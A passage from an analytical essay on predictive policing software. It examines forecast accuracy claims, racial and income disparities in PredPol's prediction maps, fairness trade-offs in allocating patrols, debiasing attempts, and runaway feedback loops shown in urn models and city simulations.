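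- The researchers left out tiles with crimes on fewer than 5% of days, and so avoided the quiet areas where forecasts are hardest.

The 90% and under-1% figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The gap is little help in judging which software is better, and none of this makes the model bad.

Rotaru and colleagues also ran their model on the Portland contest data and beat the best entry in 119 of 120 comparisons. This is a strong result, but the contestants had to forecast crimes that had not yet happened, while Rotaru and colleagues worked years later, when the results were public. Researchers who already have the results can adjust their settings until the model scores well, even without meaning to. Rotaru and colleagues say they chose the size of tiles and time steps to get the best performance.

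The researchers also used the model to look for bias in enforcement. When they raised the simulated crime rate by 10%, predicted arrests a week later rose by about 15% in well-off neighbourhoods and fell by more than 30% in the rest of the city. To check this against real events, they compared winter with summer, when crime rises by a similar percentage in rich and poor areas. Arrests per crime rose in the richer areas and fell elsewhere. They attribute this to police giving wealthy neighbourhoods priority when resources are stretched.

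This claim is that police neglect poor areas, whereas most critics of patrol maps say police give them too much attention. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had no data on where officers were and could not see whether any were moved. Arrests per crime could also fall in poorer areas because witnesses there are less willing to help, or because detectives have more cases each. The researchers worried that readers would use their results to justify heavier enforcement in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of how people interpret the Chicago findings, notes that no police department had deployed the algorithm.

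### Whether complex models beat simple ones

A police department deciding whether to buy forecasting software needs to know how much better it is than a free alternative, and researchers have often failed to test this. *Deep Learning Based Crime Prediction Models* (2024) found that neural networks for crime forecasting had rarely been compared directly, and tested the main ones under the same conditions. That helps researchers choose between neural networks, but a police analyst would also want them compared with a simple forecast made in a spreadsheet.

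In *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, Lee, SooHyun and Eck present a method that finds places that are hot spots month after month, then takes account of how many crimes each had in the most recent months. It runs in Excel, and anyone can follow each step. They report high accuracy and efficiency in Portland and Cincinnati, and suggest that researchers reconsider earlier forecasting models.

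More complex methods can still improve forecasts. Flaxman and colleagues significantly outperformed kernel density estimates in the Portland contest by using the data to choose settings that analysts usually pick by hand. They did especially well on rare crimes over short periods, where a simple count has the least data. The neural network that Albors Zumel and colleagues tested did better when it used other data as well as crime records. Even so, they concluded that extremely sophisticated algorithms cannot combine a high capture rate with a high hit rate for small areas and short periods. If software marks enough cells to capture most crimes, most of those cells will have no crime.

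Complex software therefore probably has a modest advantage, which is largest for the crimes that are hardest to forecast. For common crimes in stable hot spots, a department could get much of the benefit from its own records and a spreadsheet.

### Accurate about what the police record

All of these tests check forecasts against crimes that the police know about. In the earlier two-district example, A and B each have 80 burglaries a year, but the police record 60 in A and 40 in B. A map that marks only A captures 60% of recorded burglaries, and a map that marks only B captures 40%, though either would cover half of the real ones. A forecast that repeats the gap in the records therefore scores better than one that corrects it.

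Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims underreport the crimes in their trial, but reply that both methods faced the same problem. That makes the comparison fair if neither method uses information about unreported crime. But an analyst might know a street where victims are afraid to call the police, and put a box there. If nobody reports the next burglary, the box counts as a miss. The test therefore understates the value of the analyst's knowledge, and the error grows as the analyst knows more about unreported crime.

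Police activity can also make a forecast look more accurate. The Plainfield reports did not show whether a victim reported each incident or an officer discovered it, so the 18% match for any type of crime may include drugs that an officer found by searching someone. The forecasts did not send officers to those places in Plainfield, but where a department does follow its map, a patrol sent to a predicted area can record an offense that then counts as a correct forecast.

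## Which neighbourhoods the maps mark, and whether that is profiling

A map can forecast recorded crime well and still put most of its boxes in the neighbourhoods of one racial group. For years nobody outside PredPol could check whether its maps did this, because the company did not release its forecasts. Gizmodo, a technology news site, found them through a page on the LAPD's public website that linked to a PredPol server. The server required no password and held patrol reports for dozens of other customers.

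Gizmodo and The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, downloaded the reports in June 2020 and again in January 2021. This gave them 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, including forecasts of oil theft in Venezuela and protests in Bahrain. They kept only US city and county forces with at least six months of forecasts, and dropped predictions from outside the period when a department said it used the software. That left 5.9 million predictions for 38 jurisdictions.

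### Who lives in the marked areas

Each prediction came with the address at the centre of its box. The reporters matched these addresses to census block groups, which averaged 28 blocks and 1,600 residents, and for which the Census Bureau publishes estimates of race and income. They ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions, then compared the residents of the top 5% and the bottom 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction. Where the census gave a margin of error, they reported the lowest result.

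| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where the group's share was above average in the most-marked areas | Jurisdictions (of 38) where it was above average in the least-marked areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

On average, the Black share of the population was 28% higher in the most-marked areas than in the whole jurisdiction, the Latino share was 16% higher, and the white share was 17% lower. The gaps were much wider in some towns, such as Salisbury, Maryland, where 26% of residents in the median block group were Black, compared with 51% in the most-marked block groups.

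Across all block groups, the link between race and the number of predictions was fairly weak. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the median correlation was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. The Markup wrote that the software "relentlessly targeted" the areas of each jurisdiction with the most people of colour and poor people. That describes Salisbury better than the typical jurisdiction, and ten of the 38 jurisdictions did not follow the pattern.

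The results for income were similar. In 27 jurisdictions, households earning under $45,000 a year made up a larger share of the most-marked areas than of the whole jurisdiction, and the median correlation was 0.27. The reporters analysed race and income separately, so their results do not show how much of the racial gap would remain between areas with the same income.

They also looked up 4,001 sites of public or subsidised housing. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three quarters of these sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median block group. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast 3,276 assaults in 614 days, or more than five a day. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the department had set up too many daily shifts and so received duplicate forecasts. Many assaults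 never lead to an arrest, but unreported cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The census counts people where they live, which is not always where police would meet them. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes were on shopping centre car parks in affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods. The analysis attributed these boxes to local residents, although an officer there would mostly meet shoppers. The same error could inflate the figures for a Black neighbourhood with a busy shopping street.

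Block groups are also much larger than prediction boxes. The latest figures for single blocks dated from 2010, so the reporters checked the 135 marked block groups whose racial make-up had changed little since then. In 66% of them, the most-marked block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block, compared with the roughly 50% expected if race and predictions were unrelated. In 36 of the 46 block groups with a white majority, the boxes fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents. Every prediction in one mostly white part of Northridge, Los Angeles, fell on a block where nearly everyone was Latino. The main analysis may understate the racial gap, though this check covered only 2% of the block groups.

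The reporters filed more than 100 records requests to find out what police did with the forecasts, and eleven departments supplied arrest data. In all of them, the areas marked most often had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in Salisbury the rate was nearly seven times as high. PredPol did not use arrests as an input, so the overlap may mean that forecasts and arrests both follow crime, or that both follow where police and residents have been attentive to it. Arrests in a place were no more common on days when the software marked it than on other days. Officers may have ignored the maps, as they mostly did in Plainfield. The investigation therefore provides strong evidence of where the software recommended patrols but weak evidence of where officers went.

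PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that if some areas received more boxes, it was because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". His explanation follows almost directly from the formula. But the reporters compared predictions with data on residents and arrests and did not count victims' reports in each area, so their analysis cannot show whether the boxes were in proportion to those reports.

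MacDonald's explanation also does not apply to every customer. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences, although PredPol had said in response to Lum and Isaac's Oakland study that it did not forecast drug crime. MacDonald told the reporters that the company advises departments to leave out such offences, but each department decides.

### A version with equal patrols

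Two of PredPol's founders, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had already measured a wider gap with three other researchers in a 2018 paper, *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, which simulated patrols in Indianapolis. They fitted an ETAS-type model to the city's 2012 records of aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, and used it to mark fifty cells, each 300 metres wide, for every day of 2013. They assumed that every marked cell got the same amount of patrol, and calculated how much patrol the average member of each group would receive at home.

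Hispanic residents received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, depending on the type of crime. The model differed slightly from the one PredPol sold because its background rate for each cell used the number of white, Black and Hispanic people living nearby as well as the cell's past crimes.

The researchers then built a version meant to close the gap. Fitting a model normally means looking for the parameters with the highest log-likelihood, L. This is a score that rises when the model gave a high rate to the places and times where crimes happened, and falls when it expected crimes that did not happen. The new version maximised a different quantity:

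L − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₙ)²

Here pₘ and pₙ are the patrol per person for two racial groups, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. If all groups receive the same amount, F is zero. In the imaginary city described earlier, 28% of Black residents and 12% of white residents lived in marked areas, so F would be (0.28 − 0.12)², or about 0.026. The number χ (chi) sets the trade-off between fitting the crime data and reducing F. The model can reduce F by changing the weights on its racial population counts, which lowers the scores of cells where a heavily patrolled group lives.

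With the penalty, patrol per person was close to even for all three groups, except that Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more for assault and burglary. But the ordinary model's predictive accuracy index (PAI) was 30% to 250% higher. Because both models marked the same area, 130 to 350 crimes fell inside the ordinary map's boxes for every 100 inside the equal-patrol map's.

Mohler and colleagues argue that the equal-patrol map might beat human analysts, because its PAI was roughly 6 to 15, while they say analysts in the earlier field trial scored below 3. The figure for analysts is correct for Los Angeles, but in Maidstone the analyst's PAI was about 60. PAI is a poor way to compare regions, so neither figure shows how well an analyst would do in Indianapolis.

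PredPol did not adopt the change. MacDonald told The Markup that it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". The company also did not pass the study on to its police customers, saying it was academic work "conducted independently of PredPol". Mohler and Brantingham were both on PredPol's board at the time.

The reason about protection is better than the one about independence, and it also appears in the paper. If an area has many recorded crimes because of biased arrests, the penalty removes some of the bias, but if it has many because more people there are victims of crime, the penalty takes patrols away from them. The researchers did not try to establish which was true of Indianapolis. PredPol held that its data came from victims, so refusing the penalty was consistent with its position.

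### Four ways to divide the same patrols

Whether equal patrols would be fairer depends on how equality is measured. Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, with 10,000 residents each, and most Black residents live in East. In a year, East has 120 burglaries and victims report 90 of them. West has 60 and victims report 30. The police have 120 hours of extra patrol a week. Before the department bought predictive software, sergeants sent 100 of those hours to East.

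| Patrol in proportion to | Hours in East | Hours in West |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded burglaries | 90 | 30 |
| All burglaries, reported or not | 80 | 40 |
| The sergeants' earlier choice | 100 | 20 |

Suppose the software divides the hours in proportion to recorded burglaries. The split then matches recorded crime exactly, but East gets 30 hours more than its share of the population would give it and ten more than its share of true crime would. It still gets ten hours fewer than the sergeants gave it. Whether the allocation seems fair therefore depends on the comparison, even when all the figures are correct.

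No allocation can satisfy both the population standard and the recorded-crime standard here, because the two are linked:

patrol per resident = patrol per recorded crime × recorded crimes per resident

East has nine recorded burglaries per 1,000 residents and West has three. If both districts get one hour of patrol per recorded burglary, East gets three times as many hours per resident. If both get the same hours per resident, West gets three times as many per recorded burglary. Patrol can be equal by both measures only if the districts have the same recorded crime per resident or get no patrols.

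Software that marks only the highest-scoring cells may not meet the recorded-crime standard either. If every cell in East scored 0.03 and every cell in West scored 0.01, all twenty boxes would go to East, although a quarter of the recorded burglaries happened in West. Scores vary more within real districts, so the result would be less extreme. Still, MacDonald's point that some areas report more crime explains why they get more boxes but doesn't justify how many more.

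Matching patrols to population can greatly reduce the number of crimes captured, which is the police's own measure. The criminologist Andrew Wheeler worked through a hypothetical case in which that number fell from 30 to 17, and he expects similarly large losses in many cities (*Allocating police resources while limiting racial inequality*, 2018). He suggests that a department could more realistically promise that its software will not widen the existing racial gap in police contact. In the example, the software meets that standard because it cuts East's hours from 100 to 90. But the standard compares the software only with the sergeants' allocation, so if they had sent too many patrols to East out of prejudice, the software could go on sending nearly as many.

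### Removing inputs that go with race

SoundThinking, the company that took over PredPol's customers, has tested a method that changes the inputs and sets no target for patrols. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which two SoundThinking employees worked on with a computer scientist and two philosophers. The company's product, ResourceRouter, builds decision trees from about 150 features of each place and shift, as HunchLab did. The method measures how much each feature improves the trees' predictions and how closely that feature correlates with the share of residents who are Black, Hispanic, white or non-white.

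The method first drops features that correlate strongly with race. Then it drops those that combine a noticeable correlation with a large influence on the forecast, and retrains the model on the rest. Removing some features often makes others more influential, so the method repeats the check. It stops when no feature exceeds the limit, when accuracy has fallen by more than 10%, or after five rounds. In tests on four unnamed cities, it most often removed the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median household income. The accuracy of the forecasts did not change significantly.

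This result comes partly from the experiment's design. The researchers added extra census data to the model, and entered some of it in two forms, so that the method would have more to remove. A model that has several versions of the same information can lose one with little effect on its performance.

Accuracy may also have held up because the remaining features led the model to the same places, as Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge. Calls to the police, for example, might carry the same information as the removed features and might themselves correlate with race. The paper does not report which groups lived in the marked cells before and after, so nobody can tell whether the new maps were fairer by the standards in the table. To find out, a department would have to count the residents of the marked cells, as the reporters did.

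The paper's philosophical argument is more useful than its experiment. The paper argues that if the best available evidence shows more crime in places where one ethnic group is concentrated, it is a mistake to remove crime data from the model just because the data correlates with ethnicity, provided that forecasting crime is a legitimate police task. It adds that this argument depends on independent evidence that the group does live in high-crime areas. Police records cannot supply this evidence, because the dispute is about whether they are skewed, but a large local victim survey could.

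### What the word "profiling" requires

In February 2025 Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, a 120-page report on British police forces. It found that at least 33 forces had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had used tools that forecast where crime will happen and 11 had used tools that score individuals. The report said the result was racial profiling, "directly and indirectly", and called for a ban on both kinds of tool. Instead, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, the Home Office announced in January 2026 that it would invest £115 million in PoliceAI to spread AI tools across all 43 forces in England and Wales.

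Amnesty's main evidence about race is on stop and search. In Lambeth, south London, police began patrols influenced by risk terrain modelling in September 2020. Over most of the following year they stopped Black people at more than four times the rate of white people, and 80% of those stops led to no further action. In the West Midlands, where police use maps to forecast knife crime, the stop rate for Black people in 2024 was about 4.5 times the rate for white people.

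These disparities are wide, but they do not show what the maps contributed. In the year to March 2023, the national rates were 24.5 stops per 1,000 Black people and 5.9 per 1,000 white people, a ratio of about 4.2. Lambeth and the West Midlands were therefore close to the national pattern. However, the national figure is an imperfect benchmark because most forces had used some predictive tool. A stronger test would be to compare stops inside and outside the marked areas, before and after the police began using the maps.

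In Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*, the National Police Chiefs' Council said the public would expect police to concentrate on "areas with the most reported crime", and called visible patrols in hot spots an effective deterrent. It also acknowledged the harm that stop and search can do, particularly to Black people. The Council was defending patrols based on recorded crime, while Amnesty objected mainly to how police treat the people they meet.

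"Profiling" can refer to several different accusations, and each needs its own evidence:

- If the charge is that Black and Latino residents live under more of the boxes, a comparison with population is enough. The reporters' analysis supports this for most of the 38 jurisdictions, and the Indianapolis simulation supports it too. This is disparate impact.
- If the charge is that the map repeats a bias in the records, the comparison has to be with true crime. A gap that matches recorded crime would not refute this charge, because the records themselves are in question.
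- If the charge is that software made policing more unequal, the comparison has to be with patrols that people planned without it. PredPol's founders made one in Los Angeles and found similar arrest rates for people of colour under both kinds of map.
- If the charge is that police treat people as suspects because of their race or location, the evidence has to come from stops, searches and arrests, and from the reasons officers gave for them.

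Comparing patrols with recorded crime cannot settle any of these charges. It shows mainly whether the software did what its designers intended.

There is very little evidence on whether the forecasts led officers to stop or arrest particular people. The Markup read police reports from some of the marked neighbourhoods. In some places, most arrests followed calls from the public. In others, many were "curious cop" arrests, in which an officer on patrol approached someone although nobody had reported a crime. The reporters could not tell whether a forecast had brought those officers there. When they asked departments whether any arrest had happened because an officer was in a prediction box, most did not answer, and the rest said no or that they did not know.

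The term "racial profiling" therefore goes further than the evidence on the maps alone. PredPol's software did not classify anyone as a suspect and had no data on race. By adding "indirectly", Amnesty widens the term to include unequal effects, which is reasonable as long as readers don't take it to mean that officers or programmers selected people by race. "Geographic profiling" better describes the risk that officers will treat a box as grounds for suspicion, and a department could use its own stop records to find out whether they do.

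### Inherited suspicion and missing protection

The strongest reason to consider population, even where crime differs, is that nearly everyone in a marked area is innocent. Even if a different resident had committed each of the 120 burglaries in East, 98.8% of residents would have committed none. They would still live with three times as much patrol as people in West because of burglaries committed by some of their neighbours or by people from elsewhere. One anonymous contributor to Amnesty's report said of such tools, "It targets you based on the community you live in."

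In Decatur, Georgia, PredPol made more than 11,000 predictions for each of two block groups in almost three years, or about ten a day. At least a third of the city's low-income households lived in those two areas. People in public housing also have more to lose from meeting the police, because in some cities, including Elgin, Illinois, even a minor offence by a tenant's guest can lead to eviction. Participants in a discussion group in Essex told Amnesty that they would avoid areas that police were targeting, but people who live in a marked area can't easily do that.

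Those same residents are also the most likely victims. If the police in the example switched to equal patrols, East would lose a third of its 90 hours even though it has two thirds of the burglaries. A resident whose flat has been burgled twice may reasonably ask why the police should spend those hours in a safer district to even out a ratio. Mohler and colleagues point out that poor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods can have too little policing of the kind residents want. Officers there hurry from call to call and respond more slowly, and residents lose confidence and report less. This can happen on the same streets where police stop too many young men for no good reason.

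The argument from protection depends on patrols preventing crime. If they don't, extra patrol hours in East are only a burden, and victims lose nothing when police spread them evenly. The argument also depends on residents preferring patrols to other forms of protection. Another of Amnesty's contributors objected to "adding police" to problems that the state had caused by underfunding the area. The money for a patrol could sometimes go to locks, lighting or repairs, as it did on Newark's vacant lots, and these don't make anyone a suspect.

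The argument from suspicion assumes that more patrol means more stops. An officer who parks in a box for 15 minutes and talks to shopkeepers may deter a burglar without treating anyone as a suspect. ResourceRouter uses a 15-minute timer to encourage short visits, and after each one it blocks the box for a set period so that officers go elsewhere first. These limits reduce the time police spend on any one street, but they do not restrict what an officer does there, and 15 minutes is long enough to stop and search someone.

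## How patrols change the data behind the next map

An officer who finds drugs on someone in a prediction box creates a new record. If the department's software counts drug offences, that record goes into the next morning's calculation and raises the box's score, so another patrol there becomes more likely.

Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation produced this kind of loop by assuming that patrols add 20% to recorded crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Danielle Ensign and four other computer scientists, drops that assumption. In its model, officers record crime at exactly the rate it happens, and the forecast still goes wrong.

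### Two areas and an urn of balls

In the simplest version, a district has one officer and two areas, and the officer goes to one of them each day. An urn stands in for the software. It holds a red ball for each crime on record in the first area and a black ball for each one in the second. Every day follows the same steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area of that colour.
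3. If the officer sees a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

The urn gains no ball for the area the officer did not visit, even if a crime occurred there. The share of red balls is both the software's estimate of the first area's share of crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to that area.

If both areas have the same amount of crime, an even split of patrols would be right, but the urn does not tend toward one. The final split depends on chance and on the starting balls. From one ball of each colour, a final split near 95 to 5 is as likely as one near 50 to 50. From 609 red balls for the first area and 379 black balls for the second, the red share will end up close to 62%, and further patrols will not correct it. The officer finds crime at the same rate in both areas but visits the first more often, so the new records divide in about the same proportions as the old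 ones.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of seeing a crime on each visit to the first area and an 11% chance in the second. The first area has about 48% of the crime. The table shows what 1,000 patrols would add to the urn under different splits between the two areas.

| Patrols in the first area | Crimes seen in the first area | Crimes seen in the second area | First area's share of new balls |
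|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 | 11 | 89.1% |
| 500 | 50 | 55 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 9.2% |

In every row, the first area's share of the new balls is lower than its share of the patrols, because each visit there produces slightly less. The new balls pull its share of the urn down, so it gets fewer patrols, and so even fewer new balls. If x is the first area's share of the patrols, its share of the new balls is:

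0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

This equals x only when x is 0 or 1. At 1, a single black ball is enough to make x start falling, so 0 is the only stable value. Ensign and colleagues prove that x converges to 0 with probability 1, which means that an area with 48% of the crime ends up with none of the police.

The proof establishes where the urn ends up but not how soon, and with rates this close it takes a very long time. Each time the number of black balls doubles, the number of red ones multiplies by about 1.88. Starting from ten of each, and ignoring chance, the red share falls from a half to a third after some 30,700 recorded crimes. A single daily patrol would need almost 800 years to record that many. The red share falls faster when the crime rates are further apart. It also falls faster when the software stops using old records, as PredPol did with records more than a year old in the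 Los Angeles trial, because new records then make up more of the data.

Ensign and colleagues knew of no theorem about an urn that loses balls over time, so they simulated one in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used Lum and Isaac's data for the two parts of Oakland with the most drug records, and started with one ball for each past incident, 609 for the first area and 379 for the second. Survey-based estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first area's proportionate share of patrols was 56.7%. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn instead moved towards sending 100% of patrols there. The result was the same when they paired the first area with one that had only seven past incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day, although the first area's proportionate share was then 61%.

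### What residents' reports change

Most software also uses crimes that residents report, and those records arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose that reported and discovered incidents each carry half the weight. If x is again the first area's share of patrols, the Oakland areas add this much to the urn on an average day:

- First area: ½ × 3.69 from reports, plus ½ × 3.69 × x from discoveries.
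- Second area: ½ × 2.82 from reports, plus ½ × 2.82 × (1 − x) from discoveries.

The split stops moving when the first area's share of these additions equals its share of the patrols:

x = 3.69(1 + x) / (3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x))

The first area's share of patrols settles at 59.9%, slightly above the correct 56.7%. If patrols start at 56.7%, the area supplies 58.9% of the new records and its share rises slightly. If every patrol goes there, it supplies only 72% of the new records and its share falls. The reports therefore stop the runaway and remove more than nine tenths of the error, but not all of it. In the paper's simulations, too, the error was smaller but never quite went away.

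How much remains depends on the mix. The same calculation with other weights gives:

| Weight of reported incidents | First area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

This supports PredPol's decision to leave out drug offences. Police discover few burglaries themselves, so a burglary map belongs near the bottom of the table, where the feedback loop has little effect. The drug forecasts Piscataway received belong much nearer the top.

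But the table treats reports as independent of the police. An officer on patrol might take down a complaint that the victim would never have phoned in, or residents who see more police might decide that reporting a theft is worthwhile. Reports would then become part of the feedback loop as well. Ensign and colleagues suspect that treating reports as independent of patrols brought their result closer to the correct rate.

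The model rests on several other simplifications:

- The officer's destination is a weighted coin toss, so the area with fewer records still gets some visits. Software that marks only the highest-scoring cells can cut an area off at once.
- The software keeps only a count of crimes, with no dates, types or information about the surroundings.
- Officers discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true amount in each area. Akpinar and colleagues' Bogotá figures show how far reporting can be from that.
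- Crime rates stay fixed, and patrols prevent nothing.
- The right share of police for an area is its share of the crime, which is only one of the standards by which a city might divide patrols.

Dropping the fourth assumption has the opposite effect. Suppose the software uses only reports, and a patrol prevents a tenth of the crimes that residents would have reported that day. The first Oakland area would then settle at 56.4% of patrols instead of 56.7%, because preventing crimes there lowers its score. Engineers call this a balancing loop, the opposite of a reinforcing loop. Both loops may affect a real map, and which is stronger depends on whether officers in a box prevent more crime records than they create.

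### Discarding records to break the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. In their urn model, the colour of a drawn ball determines which area officers patrol. If the officers discover a crime there, the model draws a second ball and counts the crime only if the two colours differ. The filter therefore discards most of the incidents discovered in an area that gets most of the patrols.

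Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, but police go to the first on 900 days out of 1,000 and to the second on the other 100. They discover 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The filter discards 90% of the first area's incidents and 10% of the second's, which leaves nine in each. The filtered records correctly show equal crime.

Discarding records this way works just as well when the rates differ. With the 10% and 11% areas, the chance of adding a red ball becomes x × 0.10 × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one becomes (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. The shared factor x(1 − x) cancels, so the balls accumulate in a ratio of 10 to 11 however the patrols are divided. But throwing away 82 of 100 records is wasteful. A department could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which turns 90 and 10 into 100 and 100. Survey statisticians use the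 same correction when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

Reported incidents don't need the filter because they don't depend on where the officer went. When the software uses both reported incidents and those officers discover, the filter applies only to the discoveries, and reports from the unvisited area count at full weight.

The researchers also tested the filter on PredPol's own model, simulating a year in the same Oakland areas 300 times, with the model learning from the previous 180 days. Without the filter, the model's split varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct figure, but it also did not move steadily toward 100% as the urn's had. With the filter, it fluctuated around 56.7%, still with a lot of noise. The researchers therefore proved a runaway only for the urn, while their PredPol simulation showed an unreliable forecast that the filter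 improved.

Ensign and colleagues warn that the filter may fail if discovered and reported crime do not reflect actual crime. Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but officers search twice as many people per visit in the first and so find twice as much. The filter corrects for the number of visits but not for what officers do on them, so the records would settle at twice as much crime in the first area. It also would not correct for crimes that victims never report to the police.

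A department would also need to know which incidents officers discovered and where they had patrolled, and Plainfield's reports would not have been enough to show this. The filter also cannot correct the data for a cell that police never visit, because no correction can scale up a count of zero. With two areas, each gets some visits, but a division with 1,500 cells and twenty boxes may leave hundreds of cells without a patrol for months.

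### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues ran a simulation of Baltimore that is closer to a real city than a model with two areas and one officer. It began on 1 January 2019 with the previous year's crimes as history. Each day, a forecasting method divided the officers among the city's neighbourhoods, the officers detected some of that day's crimes, and the crimes they detected went into the next day's forecast.

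PredPol's model, the monthly density map and the yearly density map each ran in eight settings. These covered every combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and records of detected crimes alone or of detected crimes plus a random 40% that victims reported. The 40% came from national reporting rates. The results are averages of 20 runs per setting.

In the simulation, one officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two had a 75% chance and three had 87.5%. The researchers had no reliable estimate, so they chose 50% as a neutral value. That is very high, since real officers discover few crimes themselves. The simulated records therefore depend far more on officers' discoveries than real records do, which probably makes the feedback loop stronger than it would be in Baltimore.

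Accuracy in this study is the share of all crimes that the officers detected. The researchers measured fairness in two ways between racial groups and in two ways between neighbourhoods:

- The racial gap in police share is the difference between the average Black neighbourhood's share of the officers and the average white neighbourhood's.
- The racial gap relative to crime first divides each neighbourhood's share of officers by its share of crimes. A neighbourhood with 4% of the officers and 2% of the crimes scores 2.
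- The two neighbourhood measures apply the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, to the number of officers and to the ratio of officers to crimes. Zero means that every neighbourhood has the same value, and higher numbers mean more inequality.

PredPol's model did well on average, ranking first in accuracy in seven of the eight settings and second in the other. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings, the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six, and the least inequality between neighbourhoods in six. The yearly density map usually had the largest racial gaps, and the monthly one had the most inequality between neighbourhoods in every setting.

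On average, PredPol's model detected 13 percentage points more of the crimes than the monthly density map, but only 1.3 points more than the yearly one. By the last day, the yearly map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. On this evidence, a department that already keeps a year of records would gain little from PredPol's earthquake-based model.

In the results, spreading officers more evenly was closely correlated with detecting more crime, but the detection formula makes that likely. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, two officers detect 7.5 crimes on average when both patrol the same neighbourhood and ten when they patrol one each. The racial gaps had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

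The averages don't show what happened over the 300 days. The table shows how many of the eight settings got worse on each measure.

| What got worse | PredPol's model | Monthly density map | Yearly density map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods (both measures) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 6 | 3 |

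Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing is fairer than hot spots policing in the short run but amplifies bias faster, so it could become worse if it ran for longer. The long-run claim is weaker than the short-run one. PredPol's model changed much faster than the yearly density map on most measures. But the researchers say the monthly map is the better stand-in for ordinary hot spots policing, and the racial gap in police share changed fastest under that map in five of the eight settings.

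When they repeated the experiment with reporting rates of 20% and 60%, PredPol stayed ahead on average accuracy and fairness. But the monthly map developed bias fastest on two measures, and PredPol's model did on the other two. They say they cannot claim that their findings on how quickly racial bias develops hold across reporting rates. Most consistently, the method using the longest history, weighted most evenly, changed most slowly, which fits the behavior of an urn model in which older data loses influence.

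Which neighbourhoods got too many police depended on the crimes in the data. The study counts a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers is larger than its share of crimes. When the data included only aggravated assaults, the methods most often over-policed Downtown, which is mostly white, and several Black neighbourhoods, including Sandtown-Winchester. When the data included all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol's model over-policed were white, such as Mount Vernon and Canton.

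Policing drifted towards white neighbourhoods partly because they had a larger share of total crime than of assaults in the city's busiest areas. Black neighbourhoods still got more police on average in most simulations.

That drift also explains why the racial gap sometimes narrowed. If Black neighbourhoods start with more police and the loop moves officers towards white ones, the gap shrinks until the two are level and then opens the other way. In every setting where fairness seemed to improve, patrols were drifting towards a different group from the one that started with more police. Real crime also moved around during the year, and new reports could pull patrols towards a different neighbourhood for a while, so the bias did not grow steadily as it does in the urn model. The researchers stopped at 300 days partly because, over a longer run, they could not have separated the effects of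 the loop from changes in crime.

The study has other limits that affect how much Baltimore should rely on it. It treats the city's crime records as complete, so any bias in them is treated as accurate, and a neighbourhood that under-reports crime will look over-policed. It gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and its simulated patrols never prevent a crime. It also sends officers to whole neighbourhoods, not to 150-metre boxes. The researchers recommend that a city run a simulation like theirs before buying software and check the real results regularly afterwards. That is sensible if the city replaces the guessed detection rate with one from its own records.

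### Whether the fault is in the model or the data

Akpinar and colleagues blamed the data for the distorted Bogotá forecasts. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even when the data are clean. They say a model built on the near-repeat effect will impose a false pattern on crime that is scattered at random.

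One simulation scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than another. The police recorded a baseline of roughly 30% of crimes, a rate taken from British survey and police figures. The recording rate rose in cells where PredPol's model gave a high score, because more officers would notice more crime. By the tenth simulated day, the cells had begun to separate into a group with inflated records and a group without, and by day 48 the split was clear. A cell that had a few extra crimes by chance attracted police, who recorded more crimes, which attracted police again.

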